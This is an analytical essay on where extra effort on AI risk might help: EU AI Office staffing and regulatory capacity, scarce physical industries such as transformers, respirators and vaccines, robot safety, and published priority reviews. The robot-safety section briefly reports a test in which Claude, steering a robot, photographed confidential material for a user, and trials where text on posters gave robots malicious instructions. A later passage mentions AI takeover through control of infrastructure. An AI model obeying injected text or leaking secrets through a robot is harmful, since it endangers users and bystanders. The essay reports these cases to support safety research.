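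The office is hiring, but its workload is also growing. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. The same number appears in the financial statement for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and legislators agreed in May 2026. The statement, which the Council of the EU published with the proposal, estimates that the amendments create work for 53 full-time staff, 38 of them new and 15 moved from other tasks.

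That work is mostly about AI products. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For all these systems, its staff will have to examine training data and handle serious incidents and complaints. If AP's 38 people are the ones in the financial statement, they may add little to the oversight of frontier models.

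The new staff may also arrive late. AP described the expansion as under way when enforcement began, but the roughly 40 openings the Commission has advertised are for 2027, five to seventeen months after that date.

Pour Demain, a policy non-profit, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Adding 40 posts to the current 71 would make 111, 49 short of that target, even if nobody leaves and everyone in both units works on those models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued for at least 200 in the two units. Both targets come from people who want stricter enforcement, so they are better evidence of a shortage than of its exact size.

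### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, found recent advertisements offering lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Most people who would consider working at the AI Office are presumably willing to earn less, but rigid pay scales leave the office little room to improve an offer for someone it particularly wants.

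Recruitment also takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The office can hire only EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Many European specialists have already moved to the United States or to cities with more AI companies than Brussels.

The effects show in the senior posts, which have been slow to fill. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser to the office closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about nineteen months later. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on reporting by Politico.

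The office was also slow to fill ordinary posts. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. The following June it had a little over 140, so it had grown by less than half of what it had planned. Departures may explain some of the shortfall.

A bigger budget would do little to change nationality rules or a recruitment process that loses candidates. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain argues that the Commission needs both more money and a different administrative approach, with competitive pay and secure contracts. The contracts on offer for 2027 last only one year. Someone who persuaded the Commission to halve its hiring time might add more capacity than a donor who paid for several studies of AI regulation, because the change would affect every later vacancy.

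Other public bodies recruit from the same small group of people. At least two AI Office staff moved to the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, a noticeable loss for a unit of about 40. One of the safety unit's early recruits had moved the other way, from the British institute. Such moves do not increase the total expertise in public bodies, but hiring a specialist from a company does.

### Bodies that test but don't regulate

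The UK AI Security Institute, which calls itself a research organisation, reports £66 million of funding a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. It employed around 250 people in total in August 2025, according to Transformer. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. Computer Weekly reported that the institute became part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July.

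The AI Security Institute has no power to regulate. It can find a dangerous ability in a model and tell the developer and ministers, but it can't delay the model's release. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding functions. The minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

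The institute hired faster than the AI Office partly because its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and consider applicants of almost any nationality for many technical roles. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, it still has rigid promotion rules and long security checks, which can prevent experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings.

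The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, was also set up to test models under voluntary agreements and has no power to fine developers. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at $10 million a year. That figure is less reliable than the British one because it comes from an opinion article, but even a budget several times larger would be much smaller than Britain's.

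| Body | What it can do | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Regulate: demand documents and access, order changes, propose fines | More than 140 staff, over 40 in the safety unit (June 2026); €46.5 million of initial funding |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models with developers' agreement | About 250 staff (August 2025); £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
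| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models with developers' agreement | About $10 million a year (September 2026) |

An engineer choosing between London and Brussels would probably find more computing and more colleagues to learn from at the British institute. The AI Office in Brussels has stronger powers, so the engineer's findings there could lead to orders that companies have to obey, and fewer other people could have made the same findings. The choice would matter less if regulators could rely on one another's tests. Christoph mentions an international network, including the EU, the United States and Britain, that is developing shared evaluation methods.

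### National authorities and the delayed rules

National authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI products that the AI Office doesn't supervise. They are much harder to count because many countries divide the work among existing regulators. France, for example, plans to have its data protection authority oversee some AI used in recruitment and certain police uses of facial recognition, according to Mondaq's *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities*.

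Ireland was far from ready to enforce the AI Act in May 2026, less than three months before enforcement began. The Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* (2026) reports that the country had designated 13 authorities as enforcers, with a new national AI office to coordinate them. That office had a skeleton staff and no chief executive, and the government was still preparing the law that would give the regulators their powers.

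The Irish data protection regulator had already dealt with 180 AI products and services over four years. Its representative, Dale Sunderland, still asked for more staff and technical expertise, because data protection law remained the regulator's top priority. When a government adds AI to an existing regulator's duties without adding staff, the new work competes with the old for staff time.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the largest part of this work. Rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. No AI system legally counts as high-risk until the rules apply. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, the Commission said the original timetable left too little time to prepare the technical standards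 and guidance that companies need.

The delay gives national authorities sixteen more months to recruit and train staff, which should help those that mainly lack time. But a finance ministry may see little reason to pay for inspectors in 2026 if their main duties begin at the end of 2027. A regulator that waits until then to hire will face the same long recruitment process after the deadline has passed.

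The Omnibus also moves some national work to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission estimated that 53 people there could handle duties that would require 117 full-time staff at national authorities. It made this estimate to support its own proposal, but some saving is plausible, since one team can learn how a developer's products work instead of 27 teams each doing so. If that team were understaffed, however, oversight would suffer across the EU.

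### Does more capacity change outcomes?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is one of the best-studied cases of a regulator that suddenly got more staff. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

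A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this was due to staff and how much to the deadlines. In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and Fendrick (2003) related approval times to the number of reviewers and to who paid for them. They found that reviews were faster with more staff, and that the source of the money mattered much less. Their study was not an experiment, so other changes at the agency could explain part of the result.

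Faster decisions are an improvement only if they are about as good as the slower ones. The audit office found that 3.10% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. The difference is small and depends heavily on which years are compared. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Sun, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that withdrawn drugs had taken away at most about 56,000.

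The FDA's drug-review deadlines may themselves have caused harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline, and that drugs approved in those months were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If it is right, reviewers who had to decide quickly sometimes missed safety problems, and an AI regulator that accepts tight deadlines before it has enough staff could do the same.

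The drug evidence is a poor guide to AI in one respect. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so extra reviewers visibly shorten the queue. Under the AI Act, developers can release a general-purpose model without prior approval, so extra staff at the AI Office can only help by finding more breaches or making developers more careful. An experiment with pollution inspectors tested this more directly.

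Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who ran the experiment with auditors in Gujarat, also worked with the state's pollution regulator on its own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a trial on 960 industrial plants. The researchers chose a group of the plants at random and roughly doubled the number of inspections in that group. They assigned the extra visits and their timing at random within the group, while the regulator continued its usual inspections.

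The plants with more inspections complied only slightly better. The researchers think this is because the extra visits, which were random, went to the wrong plants. When officials chose where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters. Using a model fitted to the results, the researchers estimated that an inspection assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

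The regulator still had poor information about which plants polluted most, and the model implied that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against adding untargeted visits than against adding skilled staff who can identify which plants to inspect.

The AI Office has only a few frontier developers to watch, so choosing which companies to inspect is less of a problem. It is harder to know which of a developer's many models, tests and internal uses deserve attention. Extra officials who send standard questionnaires to every company could have as little effect as the random inspections. A few officials who understand how models fail and can verify what a company tells them are more likely to change what it does. Neither study tested this on AI, so the size of the effect is unknown.

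### Capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Making a regulator bigger doesn't necessarily make it more independent. Staff who come from AI companies and hope to return to them may avoid antagonizing those companies.

AI regulators are unusually exposed to this because much of the expertise and equipment belongs to the companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, is due to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. A public laboratory that relies on free use of a company's models would find it awkward to lose that access, though the credits don't prove that anyone will be lenient.

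Governments can have conflicts of interest too. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which wants European companies to adopt AI faster, and Ireland's new office has a secondary aim of promoting innovation. According to the Commission's slides, the AI Office isn't subject to the independence requirements that apply to national market regulators. Its staff could therefore face political pressure to go easy on AI companies even if no company lobbies them.

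The best reply is that weak regulators are easier to capture. Officials who can't test a model or read its code have to rely on what its developer tells them. Hiring more skilled staff reduces this dependence, provided they also have their own computers and test environments. Banning recruits from industry would remove one source of influence, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have investigated is a better compromise, though it makes the job less attractive and the office already struggles to hire.

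### Bad rules and private checks

Enforcing a bad rule well can do more harm than enforcing it weakly. Some critics worry that the AI Act will put European companies further behind their American and Chinese rivals. Others doubt that it fits current technology. Trevor Fitzpatrick of Ireland's central bank said in May that AI agents challenge the Act's assumption that a system is well defined when it goes on sale and that its risks stay stable afterwards. Christoph adds that enforcement could produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement but contains no useful safety information.

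How much this matters depends on a person's confidence in the rules. Suppose strict enforcement of a rule does 10 units of good if the rule is sound and 10 units of harm if it isn't. Someone who is 80% confident in the rule should expect a net 6 units of good from enforcing it. At 55% confidence they should expect only 1 unit, and below 50% they should prefer a weaker regulator.

Capable staff also improve the rules. The AI Office writes guidelines, helps to draft codes of practice and identifies which models pose the greatest risks, and in doing so its staff can correct for technology that legislators didn't foresee. They can also drop a pointless line of inquiry, much as Gujarat's inspectors used their own judgement about where to go. But they can't repeal a law or extend it to testing that it exempts. Someone who thinks the main duties of the AI Act are misguided therefore has little reason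 to work on enforcing them, even if the work is neglected.

The last objection is that private assessors could do the job instead. They can pay more and hire faster, and several American states are moving towards licensing them. The AI Office can already appoint outside experts for an evaluation, so it doesn't need to employ every specialist it uses. A regulator with 50 good people and a budget for contractors might manage as well as one with 160 permanent staff.

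It would still need those 50, because private assessors can't order a developer to withdraw a model, and somebody has to notice when their reports are wrong, as many were in Gujarat. Private assessment can reduce the number of engineers a regulator needs, but it increases the need for officials who can tell a good assessment from a bad one. METR and Apollo Research are trying to hire many of the same people.

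## Physical industries that AI depends on or makes more valuable

AI assessors and regulators mostly compete for skilled people. Complementary industries also need factories, materials and customers who will order in advance. Some, such as makers of grid equipment, chips and robots, support AI or turn its output into goods. Others, such as makers of respirators, air disinfection equipment and vaccines, protect people from harms that AI may worsen. Companies in the first group find it much easier to get customers to pay than those in the second.

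### Why the scarcer input matters more

Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more useful. A simple formula for complements is:

Y = 2IP/(I + P)

Y is output, I is machine intelligence, and P is physical capacity, such as factories, power lines and laboratories. The same formula gives the average speed of a car that covers half the distance of a journey at speed I and the other half at speed P. If I is 10 and P is 1, Y is about 1.82. Doubling I raises Y by about 5%, to 1.90, while doubling P raises it by about 83%, to 3.33.

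Even if the fast half took no time, the average would rise only to 2, because the slow half would take as long as before. Physical capacity matters more here only because it is scarcer. If I and P were both 1, doubling either would add 33%.

Doubling one input can cost far more than doubling the other. In this example, doubling P adds 17.5 times as much output as doubling I, so P is the better purchase only if doubling it costs less than 17.5 times as much.

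The result also depends on how easily the two inputs can replace each other. Computer simulations can replace some crash tests, for instance, but they can't replace the steel in a car. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when neither input can replace the other and rises as replacement gets easier. Below 1, output reaches a ceiling if only one input grows. At 1 or above, it doesn't. The formula has an elasticity of 0.5. The table keeps I at 10 and P at 1, gives them equal weight, and changes only the elasticity:

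| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling I | Gain from doubling P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the formula above) | 5% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 11% | 72% |
| 1.33 | 58% | 30% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 91% | 9% |

Someone who thinks AI will find ways around most physical limits should therefore expect much less from building physical capacity.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply this idea to the whole economy. Their intelligence sector covers work that people can do remotely. Their physical sector covers work that needs a body or someone's presence, including surgery and classroom teaching. Each sector has its own capital and workers, and a more general formula combines what the two produce:

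Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

τ is the weight of the physical sector, and ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If τ is one half and ρ is −1, output is 2IP/(I + P). Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, so output approaches a ceiling if AI keeps growing while the physical sector stays the same size, which they call intelligence saturation.

They expect the physical sector to lag because its inputs grow slowly. The price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months, while the capital used in the American economy grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, a rate that doubles it in about 21 years. In one simulation, AI takes over all intelligence work within five years and the stock of AI doubles every six months. Wages rise quickly and then level off, but with an elasticity of 1.33, more AI keeps raising them indefinitely.

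When the stock of AI stays fixed during automation, wages rise at first, then fall because displaced workers crowd into physical jobs and must share the equipment there. Wages peak higher if the physical sector starts with twice as much capital. Building physical capacity could therefore help workers as well as raise output.

The best historical evidence for saturation is the computer revolution. Computing power doubled about every two years for decades, yet information technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at its height in the 1990s and 2000s. Kording and Marinescu also cite a 2024 survey in which generative AI saved American workers 1.4% of their time on average, but that is weak evidence about the much more capable systems of late 2026.

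Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between intelligence and physical capacity. Kording and Marinescu borrowed 0.6 from estimates of how easily manufacturers replace workers with machines, and chose a weight of 0.2 for the physical sector as an illustration. With these values, doubling physical capacity adds much more than doubling intelligence only when intelligence is already far more abundant. If intelligence is ten times physical capacity, doubling intelligence adds 33% and doubling physical capacity adds 39%. If it is 100 times, the gains are 9% and 75%.

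Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach a similar conclusion by dividing production into many tasks that are all necessary. They call these tasks "weak links" because total output could not exceed that of any one task, even if every other task had infinite output. In their preliminary simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060.

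Bottlenecks aren't always physical. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) reports that some AI models were outperforming radiologists on certain tests by 2017, yet radiologists' pay and the demand for them are at record levels. Hospitals still need a person to handle unusual cases and take legal responsibility. More scanners wouldn't remove that need, so it is worth identifying a bottleneck before trying to relieve it.

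### The case that robots will remove the limit

Kording and Marinescu's ceiling depends on physical capacity growing slowly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues that AI could build that capacity itself. Binder assumes an AI that can do any remote job as well as a person at a competitive cost. Such an AI could also run robots, since people already operate machines remotely to perform surgery and handle radioactive material.

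The robots would be cheap compared with wages. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it saves about $5,000 a week and pays for itself in six weeks.

Binder uses official American tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. He assumes that robots and computer chips replace all human labour and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Physical output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to people instead of being reinvested, output would double every 20 months. In the formula, P would grow quickly too, and output would have no fixed ceiling.

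Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could do the remaining work. He doesn't expect a shortage of minerals to stop growth either, since mining is only about 1% of output and even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. Regulation could delay the robots, but Binder expects some state or country to allow them for the profits.

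The growth estimate is only as reliable as its starting assumption, which Binder thinks current systems are not close to meeting. His reply about the remaining tasks also depends on displaced workers being able to learn them quickly. If one of those tasks were installing high-voltage equipment, training could become a bottleneck.

Kording and Marinescu are more pessimistic about robots because the average price of an industrial robot fell only from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, and the decline is slowing. Binder thinks robot arms have been good enough for decades and lacked only a capable controller. If he is right, past prices are a poor guide to what will happen once AI can control the arms.

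Economists' models don't settle the question. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The disagreement matters less for someone choosing work for the next few years. Even if AI that met Binder's assumption arrived today, he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double. Meanwhile, investors would bid up machinery prices and construction wages. Physical capacity would be scarce at first on either view, but it would attract so much investment that it might not be neglected.

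### Scarce inputs and neglected ones

An input is scarce when buyers want more of it than sellers can supply at the usual price, but scarcity doesn't make it neglected. In Garicano's model, if AI is plentiful and needs no human help, the income goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce. That income gives other people a reason to supply more.

New supply takes time, so a shortage can last for years after investors have responded. Körding and Marinescu report in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. During those months, a donor can learn little from a shortage about whether more money is needed.

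A useful question is whether the people who benefit are also the people who pay. A data centre's owner loses money every day that it lacks the electrical equipment it needs, and will pay to have it sooner. But if a town needs masks for a pandemic that may not happen, most of the people who would benefit never order any.

### Transformers

Transformers change the voltage of electricity, which lets it travel long distances and then reach users safely. Every large data centre connected to the grid depends on them. In the United States, demand for power transformers rose by 119% between 2019 and 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. The consultancy estimated that supply in 2025 would fall 30% short of demand. Data centres are only part of the cause. New power plants also need transformers, and more than half of the smaller transformers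 that serve homes and businesses are past their expected life.

In mid-2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports that by May 2026 some buyers of high-capacity units were waiting up to four years. Manufacturers are short of copper and of the special steel used in transformer cores, and American steelmakers produce too little of that steel to meet demand.

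Transformer prices have risen by roughly 80% in five years, and some developers pay extra to reserve a place in a factory's schedule before they have chosen a site. Hitachi Energy started building a $457 million transformer factory in South Boston, Virginia, on 29 June (Hitachi Energy, 2026). The factory is part of more than $1 billion of American investment by the company and should open in 2028. Siemens is spending $421 million on a factory in North Carolina.

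Transformer manufacturing isn't neglected, even though transformers are scarce. A donor with $1 million could cover about 0.2% of the cost of the South Boston factory, which is going ahead anyway. An engineer who joined the project would have more effect if the company couldn't otherwise fill the post, but the company can offer higher pay because it has customers waiting.

Buyers who can't match a data centre's offer for transformers lose out. pv magazine warns that large renewable projects could be stranded without them. An electricity company in a poor region could have the same problem. Helping such buyers may be more neglected than making transformers for the richest customers.

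Some brokers deny that the shortage is real and blame the way companies buy. They may profit from persuading buyers to look beyond their usual suppliers, so their claim needs checking. If they are right, helping electricity companies approve more suppliers could shorten the wait for far less money than building a factory, and this work might attract much less attention.

Chips and robots also have customers and investors. Developers of robots and the AI that runs them have raised billions of dollars before selling many machines. As with transformers, neglected work is more likely to be in specialised areas such as safety than in general production.

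### Respirators

AI could make protective equipment more valuable by making attacks easier. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because an economy can't grow much until people have improved most of its weak links, while an attacker has to break only one. One of his examples is a bad actor who uses AI to hack a virology laboratory.

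Suppose a stock of masks would prevent $100 billion of damage in a severe pandemic, and the chance of such a pandemic is 0.1% a year. The stock is then worth $100 million a year. If AI doubled that chance, the stock would be worth $200 million a year, but the mask factory's ordinary customers, such as hospitals and paint shops, might not order more masks.

Spending on emergency masks has been more a reaction to the last pandemic than preparation for the next one, and many states are now discarding the masks they bought in 2020. Based on the estimate in *The Four Pillars*, reusable respirators for 30 million critical workers would cost about as much as the South Boston transformer factory. Spread over ten years, the cost would be less than $50 million a year before storage, or up to $240 million a year at current mask prices.

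The bottleneck is having enough masks before an emergency, because factories can't expand production quickly once demand surges. In 2020, American hospitals ran short of disposable masks within weeks, and many were still rationing them at the end of the year. One reason was a shortage of filter material, which reusable respirators also need.

Governments and employers are both failing to pay for masks, for different reasons. A politician who buys them spends money now, but a successor may get the credit if a pandemic comes. Employers would benefit from the masks themselves. At $50 each, masks for a power station with 60 workers would cost $3,000, so price alone can't explain why so few employers have them.

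More likely reasons are that nobody at the power station is responsible for preparing for rare pandemics, that workers would also need training and a check that the masks fit, and that managers expect the government to step in. Masks may also seem pointless if the station's fuel suppliers have none. A rule requiring critical employers to keep masks would solve several of these problems. Someone who helped a regulator write such a rule might protect more people than a donor who bought masks.

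### Vaccine production and air disinfection

Vaccines are an example of fast design and slow physical work. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its coronavirus vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. If AI had produced the same design instantly, it would have saved about two days out of roughly eleven months. AI might have found a better vaccine, but the company would still have had to test it on people and make the doses.

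Trials took most of those eleven months, and manufacturing then limited how many people could get the vaccine in early 2021. Governments had shortened the wait by paying for production before the trials finished, at the risk of wasting the money if a vaccine failed. They are less willing to spend this way when there is no emergency. In August 2025 the American government announced it was ending 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes.

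Companies on their own have little reason to keep spare factories ready. Suppose a production line costs $30 million a year to maintain, and each year there is a 2% chance of a pandemic in which it would make 100 million extra doses. At a profit of $10 a dose, the company would earn $1 billion in a pandemic, or an average of $20 million a year, so it would lose money by keeping the line. But if each dose prevented $500 of harm to other people, the line would be worth an average of $1 billion a year to them.

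The company could in theory charge far more during a pandemic, but it knows in advance that governments would probably force the price down. A government could instead pay an annual fee for the right to use the line, though much of the benefit might go to people in other countries, who don't pay its taxes.

Paying for spare capacity doesn't guarantee that it will work. In 2021, workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine at a Baltimore factory that the American government had paid to prepare for emergencies, and millions of doses went to waste. A factory that makes other vaccines in normal years is more likely to have practised staff and working equipment, so a funder could look for everyday uses for emergency capacity.

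Air disinfection would already be useful in schools and offices every winter, because filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill airborne germs, including those that cause colds and flu. But the building's owner pays, while most of the benefit goes to pupils, staff and the people they would have infected at home. Visitors also can't see whether the air is clean, which makes it hard to charge them for it. Tests that clearly showed how many infections the equipment prevents could help owners and governments decide what to buy, and a foundation could afford to fund them.

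### Is safety for robots neglected?

Robotics attracts plenty of money, but work on its safety may still be neglected. In the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a group of researchers reports that companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build robot foundation models, which are general AI models that turn instructions such as "tidy the kitchen" into movements. The researchers believe that dedicated funding for the models' safety "rounds to zero". They have an interest in the claim, because they are founding an institute for this work and asking for donations.

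The $18.7 billion is a rough figure. About $7.9 billion went to companies that focus on the models, including one whose models also have uses outside robotics. The other $10.8 billion or so went to makers of humanoid robots, who also have to pay for bodies and factories. These are totals raised by mid-2026, so they shouldn't be compared with a single year's spending on safety.

The institute's seed grant from BlueDot Impact shows that safety funding isn't zero. Public money also supports related research. A University of Pennsylvania team that studies safeguards for AI-controlled robots has funding from the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the American military's research agency, according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*. Developers do some work too. Häon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026*, the call for papers for the institute's first research workshop,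 scheduled for 12 November 2026 in Austin, lists a speaker whose job title is robot safety and alignment lead.

The field is still not crowded. Even if safety funding came to $19 million, it would be about 0.1% of what the developers have raised. The claim is probably right that very little money goes to risks specific to these new models, but it is wrong if it means that nobody pays for robot safety.

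Much of the older work on robot safety covers a narrower problem. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a second organisation called Convergent Robotics, explain that current standards mostly aim to prevent dangerous collisions. Factories often fence off robots for this reason. A household robot has to touch things to be useful, and it could do harm without hitting anyone, for example by handing a knife to a toddler.

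Safety training for chatbots may not carry over to robots. Developers often build a robot model from one that understands text and images, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots remotely. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites a test in which Claude, steering a robot, agreed to photograph confidential material for a user, although it would refuse to reveal such secrets in text. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which text on posters and bags gave robots malicious instructions. These demonstrations are early, but they are good reasons to test the robots directly.

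Customers will pay to fix some faults in robots. In published tests, robot models typically complete about 80% to 90% of their tasks, and few people would buy a machine that broke plates or froze that often. The Physical AI Safety Institute therefore leaves these everyday failures to developers. It is more concerned about robots that pass ordinary tests and then do harm because someone has hacked them or because they pursue a goal nobody intended. Buyers can't easily check for these faults, so a company gains less from preventing them.

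The neglect may not last. The EU's AI Act treats most advanced physical AI as high-risk, so the postponed rules for high-risk products will cover it. Alt and colleagues say that good technical ways of meeting those requirements don't exist yet. Researchers who develop them now could influence how companies comply.

Early work could also become obsolete, because few general-purpose robots are in use and developers are still trying very different designs. If AI systems that can do all remote work arrive first and can also run robots, as Binder expects, making those systems safe could matter more than studying today's robot models. Methods for testing real machines would be more likely to remain useful than a fix for one design.

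A newcomer needs an unusual mix of skills in robotics and AI safety, and often a robot to work on. The Physical AI Safety Institute plans 12-week fellowships that provide equipment and a mentor, two workshops a year, and a free course in 2027. Convergent Robotics plans to attack real robots to find their weaknesses. A small grant for shared equipment could achieve a lot if capable researchers are waiting for it, but the institute hasn't yet shown how many its programmes will attract.

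### Would building more speed up dangerous AI?

Some people who worry about AI think the industries that support it do harm when they succeed. A new electrical transformer can get a data centre connected sooner, which lets a company train a more powerful model before anyone knows how to control it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* adds that faster industrial growth would increase the supply of energy and computing for AI. Faster growth could also bring forward an AI takeover, because many of the ways AI could seize power involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

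The usual reply, that somebody else would build the transformer anyway, is a strong argument for not blaming an individual worker but a poor reason to choose the job. If the data centre would have opened on the same day without that worker, the worker has also done little to bring about the benefits of AI.

Much of this equipment has other uses. Transformers, for example, also serve hospitals, homes and solar farms. A shortage doesn't necessarily stop AI companies, because developers of large data centres are increasingly looking at generating power on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. If data centres can outbid other customers, refusing to build transformers could hurt those customers more than it slows AI.

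Jones's argument about weak links is another reply. Someone with a powerful model can attack a bank's computers without building a factory, while many of AI's benefits depend on laboratories, machines and electricity. Holding back all physical industry could therefore delay the benefits more than the attacks. This argument is less convincing for connecting large data centres to the grid, because the computing those centres supply can also make the models more dangerous.

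Whether to work on power for data centres depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Suppose expanding the grid brought the benefits of AI forward by a month, worth $100 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, close to a decade of world output. Raising the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would cancel the gain. People could reasonably disagree about taking such work, depending on how dangerous they think rapid AI development is and whether they expect safety measures to keep pace.

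Safety research on robots raises a milder form of the same worry, because a method that makes robots more reliable also makes them easier to sell. Alt and colleagues accept this, but argue that researchers can advance safety faster than robots' abilities by choosing carefully what to study and publish. This is easier when studying how to stop a hacked robot than when developing a general method for making robots more dexterous.

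Respirators and air disinfection don't help anyone train a model, and extra vaccine production has little effect on AI development either. People who are unsure whether faster AI would be good therefore have a further reason to prefer these protective industries. Those whose skills better fit the power industry can still choose projects that do little for AI, such as replacing old transformers that serve homes and hospitals.

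## Comparing the three areas on one scale

No published review seems to compare AI assurance, regulatory capacity and complementary industries, though reviewers have ranked AI risks, research topics and security projects.

### What published reviews compare

The broadest search began in 2025, when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Michael Dickens to look for neglected work across AI safety and governance. Dickens had three months and soon narrowed the search to two subjects: advocacy about the risk of human extinction from AI, and making advanced AI go well for animals. Dickens chose these by judgement, without numerical scores. Dickens thought policy advocacy was more neglected than technical research, and that other people were better placed to find gaps in technical research.

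Government expertise and AI safety standards appear only in Dickens's long list of other ideas, with arguments against each, and physical industries don't appear at all. Dickens thinks governments lack the will to regulate AI much more than they lack knowledge, and that hiring experts often means hiring from AI companies, which makes regulatory capture more likely. Dickens also thinks more standards would help little, because nobody is waiting for them before writing a law.

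These objections are weaker where a law already exists. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 and needs skilled people to use them. Dickens expects one or two of the ideas further down the list belong at the top, but doesn't know which.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains its scoring more fully but covers only AI security. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects for importance at a workshop, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. Projects scored higher on cost-effectiveness if they were rated more important, required less effort and were already getting less attention.

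Only two projects made the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance but missed the cost-effectiveness list, while a shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but missed the importance list. Two funders using different lists would choose mostly different projects. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells audits and simulated attacks on AI systems. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the work for bias, but the conflict of interest is still relevant because specifications for simulated attacks ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

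Other surveys leave out neglect altogether. For IAPS's *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists rated 105 technical research areas in 2025 on importance and tractability. All but one of them rated at least one area highly on both, which is encouraging but does little to narrow the choice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) ranks 24 risks using the opinions of 272 experts, who gave AI developers and governance bodies, including regulators, the most responsibility for dealing with them. Their view of who should act doesn't show where an extra person would achieve most. 80,000 Hours ranks whole problems, such as AI-enabled power grabs, and has no entry for any of the three areas.

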